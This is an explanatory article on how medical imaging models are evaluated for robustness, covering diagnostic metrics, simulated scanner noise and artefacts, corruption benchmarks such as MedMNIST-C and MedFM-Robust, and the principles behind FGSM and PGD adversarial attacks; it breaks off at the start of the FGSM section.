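# Noise tests, FGSM and PGD attacks, and out-of-distribution detection in the evaluation of medical imaging models

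## What the tests measure and the terms they use

A medical imaging model is a program, almost always a deep neural network, that takes an image of a patient's body and returns a medical finding, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or where a tumour lies on a brain scan. Developers usually score a model on images that resemble the ones it learned from, but in hospitals it also receives images that are noisy or blurred, come from a different scanner or, in a few cases, show the wrong body part. An attacker could in principle also alter an image to cause a misdiagnosis. Robustness testing is meant to show how a model behaves on such images before hospitals use it.

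### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel. A classification model passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights, and produces one score per class. It then converts the scores into probabilities. If only one class can be right, it usually does this with the softmax function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a patient can have several conditions at once, it applies a sigmoid function to each score separately. CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier that researchers often use as a benchmark, uses sigmoids. In *A knee cannot have lung disease*, Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) trained a version with 15 outputs, 14 for findings such as pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and one for "no finding". A threshold, often 0.5, then turns each probability into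 a yes or a no.

As *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains, a segmentation model outlines a tumour or organ by classifying every pixel. It gives each pixel a probability of belonging to the structure, and the pixels above a threshold form the shape. Because segmentation is also a form of classification, testers can use the same robustness tests on segmentation models as on models that classify whole images.

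Developers split a collection of images into three parts. They fit the model's weights on the training set, choose settings on the validation set, and score the model on the test set once, at the end. Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, give 80, 10 and 10 percent as a rule of thumb, and add that all three parts should come from the same data-generating process. Wollek and colleagues divided the 112,120 X-rays of the public ChestX-ray14 collection into 78,468 for training, 11,219 for validation and 22,433 for testing, with no patient in more than one part. A good result on those 22,433 images shows that the model works on new patients, but it isn't evidence that the model would work at a new hospital, because all the images came from the same collection.

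### The scores

Suppose a model examines 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a pneumothorax. The following counts are invented for illustration.

| | Model answers "pneumothorax" | Model answers "none" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, here 890 of 1,000, or 89%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model correctly identifies, here 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A program that answered "none" for every patient would have an accuracy of 90%, one point higher than this model, but would miss every case of disease. When a robustness study reports accuracy alone, the reader therefore needs to know how many of the images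 came from healthy patients.

All three figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A model can have high accuracy and a low AUROC. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) reported a pneumothorax classifier with a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) of 93.99% and an AUROC of only 0.61, presumably because most of the test images belonged to one class.

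AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If blur lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would stay the same, but a clinic using a fixed threshold of 0.5 could start to miss most of its cases.

For outlines the usual score is the Dice overlap. If X is the set of pixels that the model marked and Y the set that an expert marked, then

Dice = 2|X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|),

which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Small structures fare badly under this formula. Shift the outline of a square lesion sideways by one pixel, and Dice falls to 0.975 if the lesion is 40 pixels wide but to 0.75 if it is 4 pixels wide. The threshold matters here too. *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of brain-scan studies, found several that had picked the threshold afterwards, so as to maximise Dice on the test set itself. Results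 of that sort are upper bounds.

Choosing the right score is hard enough that an international consortium wrote a long guide to it, *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). Among other things, the guide warns against pooling images from several hospitals into one average, as though they were a single sample. This is a serious fault in robustness tests, because a model can fail at one small hospital and barely change the overall figure.

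### Loss and the input gradient

During training, a single number called the loss measures how wrong the model is. For classification, the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training computes the gradient, which is the set of slopes describing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and uses it to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls.

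An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each *pixel*. The result, called the gradient with respect to the input, is a map the size of the image, positive where brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative where darkening it would. FGSM follows this gradient for one step, and PGD follows it for many.

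A model can tolerate visible noise and still fail under an invisible attack, basically because the attack's tiny pixel changes add up while random changes mostly cancel. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the harm from such small changes using a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average magnitude m and every pixel changes by a tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the output moves by εmn. Random changes of the same size have an expected effect of zero and, if the weights are all of similar size, a typical effect of about εm√n. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the attack's effect is about 224 times the typical random effect. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave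 linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

### How large a change is

An 8-bit image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Developers rescale these numbers before feeding them to the network, commonly to a range of 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. One grey level is 1/255 on the 0 to 1 scale and 2/255 on the −1 to 1 scale. The code library *TorchXRayVision* (2021) uses a range of −1024 to 1024, where one grey level is about 8.

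The choice of pixel scale can double or halve the apparent strength of an attack. Ma and colleagues rescaled their images to between −1 and 1 and reported attacks with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel, of 1/255. If that budget refers to the rescaled pixels, it amounts to half a grey level in an 8-bit image. The meaning of a budget also depends on bit depth. Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to changes below 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit file discards them. Many X-ray files, however, have 16 bits per pixel, which allows 65,536 values, so a change of 1/255 of the range spans about 257 steps.

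Testers also summarize the change to a whole image as a single number, usually one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at every pixel. If every pixel of a 224-by-224 image brightens by one grey level (1/255 on a 0-to-1 scale), the L-infinity norm is about 0.004 and the L2 norm is about 0.88. If a single black pixel turns white, both norms equal 1. A faint change everywhere and a conspicuous dot are therefore nearly equal under the L2 norm but differ by a factor of 255 under L-infinity. Most attack tests on medical images use L-infinity.

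Either norm is a proxy for the requirement that the change leave the correct diagnosis the same. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) includes a direct check of this requirement. One clinician compared attacked X-rays with the originals and kept the same interpretation in 95.9% of cases, although the attack had lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.44. Few studies include even a single-clinician check.

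### Three questions about one model

In a corruption test, the tester degrades images with noise, blur or a motion artefact, chosen without reference to the model, and measures how far the model's score falls as the severity rises. In an attack test, the tester searches for the most damaging change within a small budget and reports robust accuracy, the share of images the model still gets right. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detection test measures whether a score computed from the model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, regardless of diagnosis. This result is often an AUROC too, but here "positive" means unfamiliar rather than diseased.

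A model can withstand nearly all random changes to an image and still fail a worst-case test. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) explains the difference using the set of all images within a given distance of the original. A worst-case test searches that set for the image with the highest loss. The paper's own measure, probabilistic robustness, is the share of randomly drawn changes that leave the answer correct. If 999 in 1,000 random changes to an X-ray leave the answer correct, the model's probabilistic robustness on that X-ray is 99.9%, but it fails the worst-case test if the attack finds the remaining change.

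In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026) trained a small classifier, ZACH-ViT, to separate pneumonia from normal lungs using 50 chest X-rays per class. It scored 0.813 on unaltered test images and modestly lower, 0.775, when averaged over five corruptions at three severity levels each. Averaged over attack budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, its score fell to 0.282 under FGSM and 0.231 under PGD. They call the score "AUC@0.5", which could mean a full AUROC or an area computed from yes-or-no answers at one threshold. Chance is 0.5 in either case, so the attacked model did far worse than chance. A classifier like this also has no output for "this is not a chest", so it would return a probability of pneumonia even for an X-ray of a knee. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero did not test this, but Wollek and colleagues tested CheXNet on X-rays of hands, arms and other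 body parts. Without an added detector, the model rejected none of them, for an AUROC of 0.5.

The same chest X-ray classifier can appear almost unaffected by noise, fail badly under attack, and fail to flag images unlike those it was trained on. All three tests relate to distribution shift, which is any difference between the images a model learned from and those it receives in use. Corruptions such as noise imitate some forms of shift, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is meant to identify it. Attacks are a more unusual case because ordinary practice does not produce such images by accident.

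### Four views of what to test

Researchers disagree about which of these results deserves the most weight.

Zhang and colleagues argue for testing realistic degradation, such as poor focus and ageing equipment, because it is routine in medical practice, while worst-case settings may represent that practice poorly. In their view, a hospital needs to know how likely an error is under the conditions it will actually face.

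In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) proposed adversarial examples as a standard worst-case test for medical models, arguing that random noise cannot reproduce hard, ambiguous cases. They acknowledged that adversarial images may never occur naturally. They reported that two skin-lesion classifiers fell from 81% and 80% accuracy on clean images to 63% and 56% under attack, a difference that the ordinary test set had not revealed.

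Out-of-distribution detection tests measure whether a model can flag images outside the range on which it was validated. No developer can train for every kind of image, so a safe system should decline to diagnose such images. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) starts from this principle and applies it to images of the wrong kind, badly prepared images, and images of diseases absent from the training data.

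One argument for testing only on real outside data is that simulated blur and computed attacks are guesses about what will go wrong, while images from a hospital that contributed nothing to training contain the problems that actually occur there. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero partly agree. They think corruption and attack tests reveal different things, but write that their benchmark does not replace external validation or a silent trial in the setting where the model will be used.

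## Testing with added noise and degraded images

Corruption tests expose a model to the kinds of poor images that every hospital produces. Patients breathe or shift during a scan, detectors age, and radiographers keep the radiation dose low to protect patients, which makes images grainier. Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) note in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* that motion alone degrades a substantial fraction of clinical MRI scans and can force staff to repeat them. In *Analysis of deep learning-based segmentation of lymph nodes*, Bloom, Mathai and colleagues (2025) give the example of the reduced-dose CT scan that accompanies a PET scan.

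The test also requires few resources. The tester does not need access to the model's weights, and the existing labels still apply because noise does not move the anatomy. Bloom and colleagues copied the experts' outlines of lymph nodes from each full-dose scan onto its noisier versions. Simulation also lets testers compare the same chest at full, half and quarter dose, which is rarely possible with real images. A hospital would have to irradiate the patient three times, which Erenstein, Krijnen and colleagues (2025) rule out on ethical grounds in *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence*.

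### The physics of noise

The simplest model adds a random number from a bell curve to each pixel x:

y = x + σε,

where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the strength. This is Gaussian noise. It describes a detector's electronics fairly well, because there many small independent disturbances add up.

X-ray images also contain noise because photons arrive at the detector at random. If a detector element receives an average of λ photons, the count follows a Poisson distribution with standard deviation √λ, so the relative noise is 1/√λ. For an average of 10,000 photons, the standard deviation is 100, or 1%. At a quarter of the dose, the average falls to 2,500 and the standard deviation to 50, so the relative noise doubles to 2%.

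In CT the body absorbs most of the photons before they reach the detector, so noise depends on the path. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), a comparison of methods for turning raw CT measurements into pictures, uses the standard formula:

N ~ Poisson(I₀e^(−p)), p̂ = −log(max(N, 1)/I₀).

Here I₀ is the number of photons sent along a ray, p is the total absorption along it, N is the number of photons that arrive and p̂ is the scanner's noisy estimate of p. With I₀ = 100,000, the noise on the thickest ray is about 1 to 2%, so only about 2,500 to 10,000 photons get through. Rays through thick parts of the body are therefore much noisier than rays through its edge. In *Learned denoising with simulated and experimental low-dose CT data*, Kiss, Biguri and colleagues (2025) also add cross-talk, in which neighbouring detector elements share some signal, and Gaussian noise from the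 electronics.

Electronic noise matters mostly when few photons reach the detector. Measurements in *Obese patient imaging* closely followed the expected relation between noise and dose at 2 milligrays and above, with correlations over 0.99. Below that dose they deviated, though less on newer photon-counting scanners. Simulating a very low dose with the Poisson formula alone will probably produce images with too little noise.

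An MRI scanner records radio signals in a grid of numbers called k-space. Each number gives the strength and position of one pattern of stripes across the whole picture, and a Fourier transform adds these patterns together to form the image. The numbers are complex, and their real and imaginary parts both pick up Gaussian thermal noise. Most of that noise comes from the patient's body, according to *A review on statistical noise models for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* by Aja-Fernández, Vegas-Sánchez-Ferrero and Tristán-Vega.

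Radiologists usually look at the magnitude of the complex image, which is

M = √((A + σε₁)² + (σε₂)²),

where A is the true signal and ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. M follows a Rician distribution, whose density is

p(M) = (M/σ²) exp(−(M² + A²)/2σ²) I₀(AM/σ²),

with I₀ here standing for a modified Bessel function. In bright tissue this is close to Gaussian, as *Nonlocal Means-Based Denoising for Medical Images* explains. Where there is no signal, as in the air around the head, M cannot go below zero, so noise lifts the average to about 1.25σ. Mielcarz and colleagues used values of σ from 0.07 to 0.15 of the intensity range. On a scale of 255 grey levels, that turns black air into a grey of about 22 to 48. Plain Gaussian noise with negative values clipped to zero would raise the air only a third as much.

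The Rician formula is exact for a scanner with one receiving coil. Modern scanners can have 32 or 64 coils, and many skip part of k-space to save time. Aja-Fernández and colleagues show that the reconstruction then makes the noise stronger in some parts of the image than in others and can give it a different distribution.

Ultrasound and optical coherence tomography (OCT, which scans the retina with light) build pictures from reflected waves. Echoes from many tiny structures reinforce or cancel one another and leave a grain called speckle. Testers usually model it as

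y = x(1 + σε),

so the noise grows with the signal. Bright tissue becomes grainy while black fluid stays black.

### Artefacts of each kind of scanner

Many scanner faults leave a pattern in the image, unlike noise, which is random from pixel to pixel. Mielcarz and colleagues made several of the MRI patterns by editing k-space. Adding a very large value at two points of k-space, as radio interference can do, covers the image in stripes. Weakening every third line of k-space produces faint displaced copies of the head, called ghosts. They resemble the ghosts caused by patient movement, although the simulation does not model the movement itself. Discarding the outer part of k-space blurs fine detail and leaves ripples, known as Gibbs ringing, beside sharp edges.

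They also simulated a bias field, a slow change in brightness across the scan, by multiplying each point by a factor that falls from 1 at the centre to 1 − 0.75λ in the corners. At their mildest setting, λ = 0.6, the corners keep 55% of their brightness. At the strongest, λ = 1.4, the factor is negative in the corners, so they clip to black.

Mielcarz and colleagues applied seven corruptions to brain scans and measured how far they shifted the internal representations of five pretrained 3D networks. The size of the shift depended on both the network and the artefact, and neither more training data nor training on brain scans alone guaranteed stability. A separate tumour-segmentation model was most affected by ghosting and Rician noise, and its weaknesses only partly matched those of the five networks. Testers therefore can't use the stability of a pretrained network to predict how corrupted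 scans will affect a diagnostic model built on it.

Ring artefacts appear in CT images when some detector elements respond more strongly than others. *Improving Artifact Robustness for CT Deep Learning Models Without Labeled Artifact Images* (2025) simulates them from a finished image. The method projects the image into a sinogram, the set of measurements taken from all angles, then distorts the sinogram and reconstructs an image from it. Projection and reconstruction introduce errors of their own, so the method also reconstructs an image from the undistorted sinogram, subtracts it from the distorted one, and adds only the difference to the original image.

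Two papers list corruptions for a wide range of scanners. *RobustMedSAM* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a segmentation model trained to withstand degraded images, and *MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for large pretrained medical models. Both also apply general corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, blur and brightness changes, to every modality.

| Modality | Further degradations in Li and colleagues | Artefacts in Cui and colleagues |
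|---|---|---|
| X-ray | Poisson noise | Scatter, exposure changes, grid patterns |
| CT | Poisson noise, stepwise motion | Metal streaks, beam hardening (a falsely dark centre) |
| MRI | Rician and Rayleigh noise, stepwise motion | Bias field, ghosting |
| Ultrasound | Speckle, salt-and-pepper noise (stray black and white pixels) | Acoustic shadows, repeated echoes |
| OCT | Speckle | Shadows, blinks, defocus |
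| Endoscopy | Motion blur, zoom blur, compression | Reflections, bubbles |
| Pathology slides | Camera noise, colour changes | Stain variation |

### Running the test

The tester first chooses corruptions that the scanner could plausibly produce, then sets a scale of severity levels, usually five. The tester then runs the locked model on every corrupted copy of the test set, with the same weights, preprocessing and decision threshold. Retraining the model on noisy images is a different test. *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* did both. It first added noise only to the test inputs of models trained on clean data, then retrained the models on noisy data to see whether their ranking recovered. The first result applies to the models as a user would receive them.

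The outcome is a curve of score against severity for each corruption. Testers often reduce the curves to a mean drop. At severity s, for a set of P corruptions, Cui and colleagues define it as

Δ(s) = (1/P) Σ (clean score − score under corruption p at severity s).

The mean across the five levels is useful for comparing models but can hide a sudden drop in performance. A model that loses 10 points at every level has the same mean as one that loses nothing at levels 1 to 4 and 50 points at level 5. A clinic with mildly noisy scanners would much prefer the second model, provided its images never reach level 5.

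Severity levels rarely correspond to anything a hospital measures. Mielcarz and colleagues chose theirs by looking at the images, and warn that they are not clinical quality grades. Their five contrast settings are not in order of severity, since some brighten the mid-tones and others darken them. In *MedMNIST-C*, a benchmark described below, the brightness multiplier might run from 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5, but there is no reason to think that level 3 brightness is as harmful as level 3 blur.

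### Matching severity by structural similarity

Cui and colleagues tried to put all corruptions on one scale with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the original with the altered image in small windows:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

In each window, μ is the mean brightness of an image, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by numbers near zero. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images. Level 1 of *MedFM-Robust* covers SSIM values from 0.90 to 0.98, and each further level covers a lower band, down to 0.50–0.59 for level 5. For each corruption, a binary search looks for a setting that gives an SSIM in the target band. Some corruptions never reach level 5, so the averages at different levels may not cover the same corruptions.

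Setting levels by SSIM is more systematic than choosing them by eye, but equal SSIM does not mean an equal loss of diagnostic content. Doubling every pixel value without clipping lowers SSIM to about 0.64, which is level 4, yet the image loses no information and a radiologist could undo the change with a brightness control. Erasing a nodule 4 pixels wide from an image of 224 by 224 pixels removes the finding, but SSIM stays above 0.99, which is too mild a change even for level 1. With windows 11 pixels across, fewer than 200 of some 50,000 windows touch the nodule.

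In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*, Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) degraded brain MRI scans and chest X-rays, restored them with AI, and passed the results to diagnostic models. As they increased the degradation of the MRI scans, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel error, fell by more than 10 decibels, meaning that squared error rose more than tenfold. The Dice overlap for tumours varied by only about 3%. On the X-rays, the mean AUROC varied by 1%. They found similar trends when they measured image quality by SSIM. These results show that a similarity score can fall sharply with little change in diagnostic performance. However, the restoration step may have protected the diagnostic models, so the experiment doesn't prove that they would tolerate the raw noise.

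### What the benchmarks found

Most current corruption tests for medical images follow the pattern of *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024), which adapted a benchmark for everyday photographs. It uses 12 public medical datasets covering nine imaging modalities, at 224 by 224 pixels, with corruptions chosen to suit each. Ultrasound images get speckle but no stain deposits, and skin photographs get the black corners that a dermatoscope leaves. Each corruption has five severity levels.

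Their main score uses balanced error, which is 1 minus the average accuracy across classes, so the commonest class can't dominate. For each corruption c, they sum a model's balanced error over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network:

BE(c) = Σₛ BE(model, c, s) / Σₛ BE(AlexNet, c, s).

A relative version subtracts each model's clean error first, to measure the drop rather than the final error. The underlying balanced accuracies, averaged over the 12 datasets, are easier to read:

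| Model | Clean images (%) | Corrupted images (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 15.8 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 19.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 20.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 14.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 6.9 |

Accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to accuracy on corrupted ones. DenseNet121, the type of network behind CheXNet, beat the vision transformer ViT-B/16 by a point on clean images but trailed it by nearly 13 on corrupted ones. Comparisons between models also depend on the measure used. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet but had a worse relative score (114, against AlexNet's 100). This is probably because the score averages ratios to AlexNet's results, so a corruption that barely hurts AlexNet can inflate every other model's score.

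Di Salvo and colleagues also trained models on the corruptions. A small network, ResNet18, had an average area under the curve of 84.1% on the corrupted test sets. Training with random corruptions from the benchmark added 9.2 points. When they kept whole families of corruption, such as blur, out of training and tested on those, the gain shrank to 4.0 points. RandAugment, a generic augmentation method, added 3.9. More than half of the improvement therefore depended on training with the same kinds of corruption that appeared in the test.

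Li and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which a model scored higher on degraded images than on clean ones. On clean images, their *RobustMedSAM* had a Dice score of 0.620, and SAM, the general-purpose segmentation model it builds on, had 0.621. On degraded images, SAM fell to 0.613 while *RobustMedSAM* rose to 0.719. Li and colleagues had applied the segmentation loss only to degraded images during training, and since damage does not make organs easier to see, the model had probably adapted to the artificial damage. They acknowledge that none of the rival models received such training and that the method still needs testing on real artefacts. To interpret a high score on corrupted images, buyers need to know which corruptions the developer trained on.

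*MedFM-Robust* extends this kind of test to larger models. It has 40 perturbations, 12 general and 28 specific to medicine, across eight modalities. The general set includes rotation, scaling and shifting as well as noise and blur. Cui and colleagues tested MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two segmentation models derived from SAM, after adapting each to new data in five ways. They scored the outlines by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines divided by the total area they cover.

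Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, gave the smallest mean drop in IoU, 0.025. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, gave the largest, 0.048. LoRA's drop grew from 0.028 at low severity to 0.065 at high severity. Most of the gap between the two methods came from SAM-Med2D, which lost an average of 0.051 with LoRA and 0.019 with full fine-tuning under the general corruptions. MedSAM lost 0.025 with LoRA and 0.021 with full fine-tuning. LoRA also did worse on clean images in these tests.

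Of the 15 most damaging perturbations in the segmentation tests, 9 were specific to medicine, including motion in OCT scans. Cui and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks may underestimate the risk in practice. The count is weaker evidence than it appears, because 28 of the 40 perturbations are medical, so a random 15 would include about 10 medical ones. The results for individual datasets are also mixed. Medical corruptions harmed fully fine-tuned models more than general ones did on skin lesions and two structures of the eye, but less on brain tumours and endoscopy. Still, a test without the medical corruptions would have missed several of the worst failures. *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias* (2026) uses a list without medical corruptions, from a benchmark called MediMeta-C. All seven of its corruption types, including motion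 blur, Gaussian noise and pixelation, could also occur in ordinary photographs.

Cui and colleagues also tested five vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. On questions about medical images, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored highest on clean images, at 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images were corrupted. MedGemma, a medical model also from Google, lost 3.1 points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about newer ones. The figures are also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, that the largest loss from any single perturbation was about 8 points. Given Gemini's large loss, an average over all five models should be higher than that, so the 8-point figure may exclude Gemini.

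The medical models lost the most accuracy in visual grounding, where the model must draw a box around a named structure. MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3%, and its successor MedGemma-1.5 from 69.2% to 29.0%. An answer counts as correct only if its IoU with the expert's box is at least 0.5, so a small drop from 0.52 to 0.48 makes a correct answer incorrect. Captioning performance hardly changed. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, because they had adapted the models with LoRA for grounding but not for captioning. The two tasks also differ in how much precision they require, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

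### Estimating how often the answer fails

A mean drop describes a whole test set, whereas the probabilistic robustness of Zhang and colleagues starts with a single image. For an image x with correct label y, it is

R(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y],

where f is the model and δ is a random change no larger than γ. The tester estimates it from n random draws.

If the model gets all n right, its true failure rate p may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

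p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 300, the limit is 0.99%. The limit is approximately 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 draws. The test can easily miss failures rarer than the limit. For example, a model that fails on one random change in 1,000 would pass all 300 draws about 74% of the time.

Testing a model on 300 noisy copies of one X-ray gives a limit on its failure rate for that X-ray alone. Hospitals usually want to know the average failure rate across patients, and testers can get a limit on that by adding noise to one X-ray from each of 300 randomly chosen patients.

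Zhang and colleagues measured probabilistic robustness on PathMNIST, a collection of bowel-tissue images in nine classes. ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the clean images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% under defocus and 40.20% under motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but barely more robust to motion blur, at 40.74%. These percentages apply only to the distribution of blur the testers chose. If a laboratory's microscopes rarely blur images that badly, its failure rate will be much lower. Predicting the failure rate in a clinic requires measuring how often each degradation occurs there and how severe it is.

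### Is it really scanner noise?

Critics object that most of these benchmarks add noise to a finished image, often a small 8-bit one, whereas real noise enters at the detector. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) points out that CT noise is not Gaussian and has a complicated spatial structure. Reconstruction spreads each error in the raw data along lines through the image. Imitating this noise requires either simulating the scanner's physics or using a generative model.

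Later processing changes the noise again. A CT viewer maps a chosen band of values to 256 grey levels and turns everything outside it black or white, which hides any noise there. Shrinking the image has a larger effect. If software reduces an X-ray from about 2,000 pixels across to 250, each new pixel averages a block of 8 by 8 old ones, and independent noise falls to about an eighth. If a benchmark adds noise after shrinking the image, that noise is not reduced by the averaging.

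Erenstein and colleagues' results fit this account. They measured noise in X-rays of a plastic chest phantom at several exposures, used the measurements to simulate half and quarter doses on full-size patient images, and then shrank the images for their classifiers. Across seven labels, the AUROC changed by an average of 0.005 at 254 by 305 pixels and 0.002 at half that resolution. The largest change was 0.014. Even at a quarter of the dose, SSIM stayed above 0.99, so the added noise would be too mild for even the mildest level of *MedFM-Robust*. The comparison is loose because SSIM depends partly on resolution and the assumed brightness range, but benchmark noise may well be far harsher than the noise in images such a classifier will process.

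The objection is valid for careless tests, and the remedy is to add the noise before image reconstruction. *Self-Supervised Diffusion MRI Denoising via Iterative and Stable Refinement* (2025) takes raw MRI data from a public collection and adds Gaussian noise to the real and imaginary parts of each coil's k-space. Reconstructing the image then produces the correct noise pattern. This is harder for CT because, as Kiss and colleagues note, manufacturers usually treat the raw data as proprietary.

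Bloom and colleagues got around this with a tool that works from finished CT images. It projects the image back into a sinogram, generates noise there, filters it to match the texture of the scan's own noise, reconstructs the noise as an image, and scales it to the chosen dose before adding it. They then tested a lymph-node model that had learned only from full-dose scans, using 61 patients with 4,878 annotated nodes:

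| Dose | Sensitivity (%) | Share of detections that were real nodes (%) | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 83.8 | 70.7 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 83.5 | 71.4 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 82.6 | 72.7 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 79.1 | 74.8 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 70.4 | 77.8 | 0.74 |
| 5% | 60.0 | 79.3 | 0.70 |

As the dose fell and the noise grew, the model raised fewer false alarms but missed more nodes, so its F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, hardly changed at first. It was 76.8% at full dose and 76.9% at quarter dose, although the number of missed nodes rose from 786 to 1,020. Segmentation worsened most for small nodes, whose Dice score fell from 0.82 at full dose to 0.68 at 5% dose, while that of large nodes fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. A second model, trained on both full-dose and reduced-dose scans, still found 73.8% of the nodes at 5% dose.

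Here the severity scale is radiation dose, which a radiology department controls, so the department can use the table to estimate how far it could lower the dose before the model starts to miss many nodes. That limit depends on the task: a quarter dose made almost no difference to classifiers of shrunken chest X-rays, but it lowered the lymph-node model's sensitivity by nearly 5 points.

Adding noise to the raw scan data instead of the finished image does not guarantee realism. Wohlrapp and colleagues converted ordinary chest X-rays into sinograms before adding Poisson noise, although a plain X-ray is a single projection and has no sinogram. Even careful simulation does not fully reproduce real noise. Kiss and colleagues scanned the same objects at tube powers of 90 and 3 watts, then compared the real noise in the 3-watt scans with simulated noise of the same level. Judged on the final images,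 networks trained on real noise denoised real scans better than networks trained on simulated noise.

It is less clear how much that gap matters for testing a diagnostic model. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* describes an earlier experiment on lung nodules in which training with physically simulated CT noise worked no better than training with plain Gaussian noise. It also cites a study in which training on simulated MRI motion made a segmentation model more robust to real artefacts. Simple simulations can evidently help in training, at least for some tasks. But to report a failure rate at a particular dose, a tester needs noise that matches that dose, which requires measurements from the scanner.

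## Testing with FGSM and PGD attacks

Even a realistic noise test covers only a small sample of the changes that could happen to an image, while an attack test searches for the most harmful one.

Random changes to an image mostly cancel out, so sampling them is a poor substitute for searching for changes that cause errors. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a network that read handwritten digits. FGSM made it misread 89.4% of the test images. After they retrained it with random changes of the same size at every pixel, it still misread 86.2% of the attacked images.

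Vulnerability to these attacks matters in medicine even if nobody ever attacks a hospital. A radiologist cannot see a change of one grey level, so no diagnosis should depend on it. If such a change reverses a model's answer, the model is responding to patterns that no clinician would use. Goodfellow and colleagues give an example simple enough to inspect, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adding the most damaging pattern raised the error rate to 99%, although to a human eye that pattern has nothing to do with the difference between a 3 and a 7. Ma and colleagues found that on attacked medical images, heat maps of the regions behind the model's answer moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. A successful attack shows that a faint pattern can outweigh the anatomy in a model's answer, but it doesn't show that such patterns decide the answer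 on ordinary scans.

If no change within the budget makes the model err on an image, then noise, compression and rounding errors within that budget can't either. Worst-case testing therefore also offers an assurance that sampling can't. But the budgets are small. A common one, 8/255, is about 0.03 of the intensity range, while the MRI noise in Mielcarz and colleagues' tests had a standard deviation of at least 0.07, so a model could pass the attack test and still fail on a noisy scan.

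### FGSM: one step

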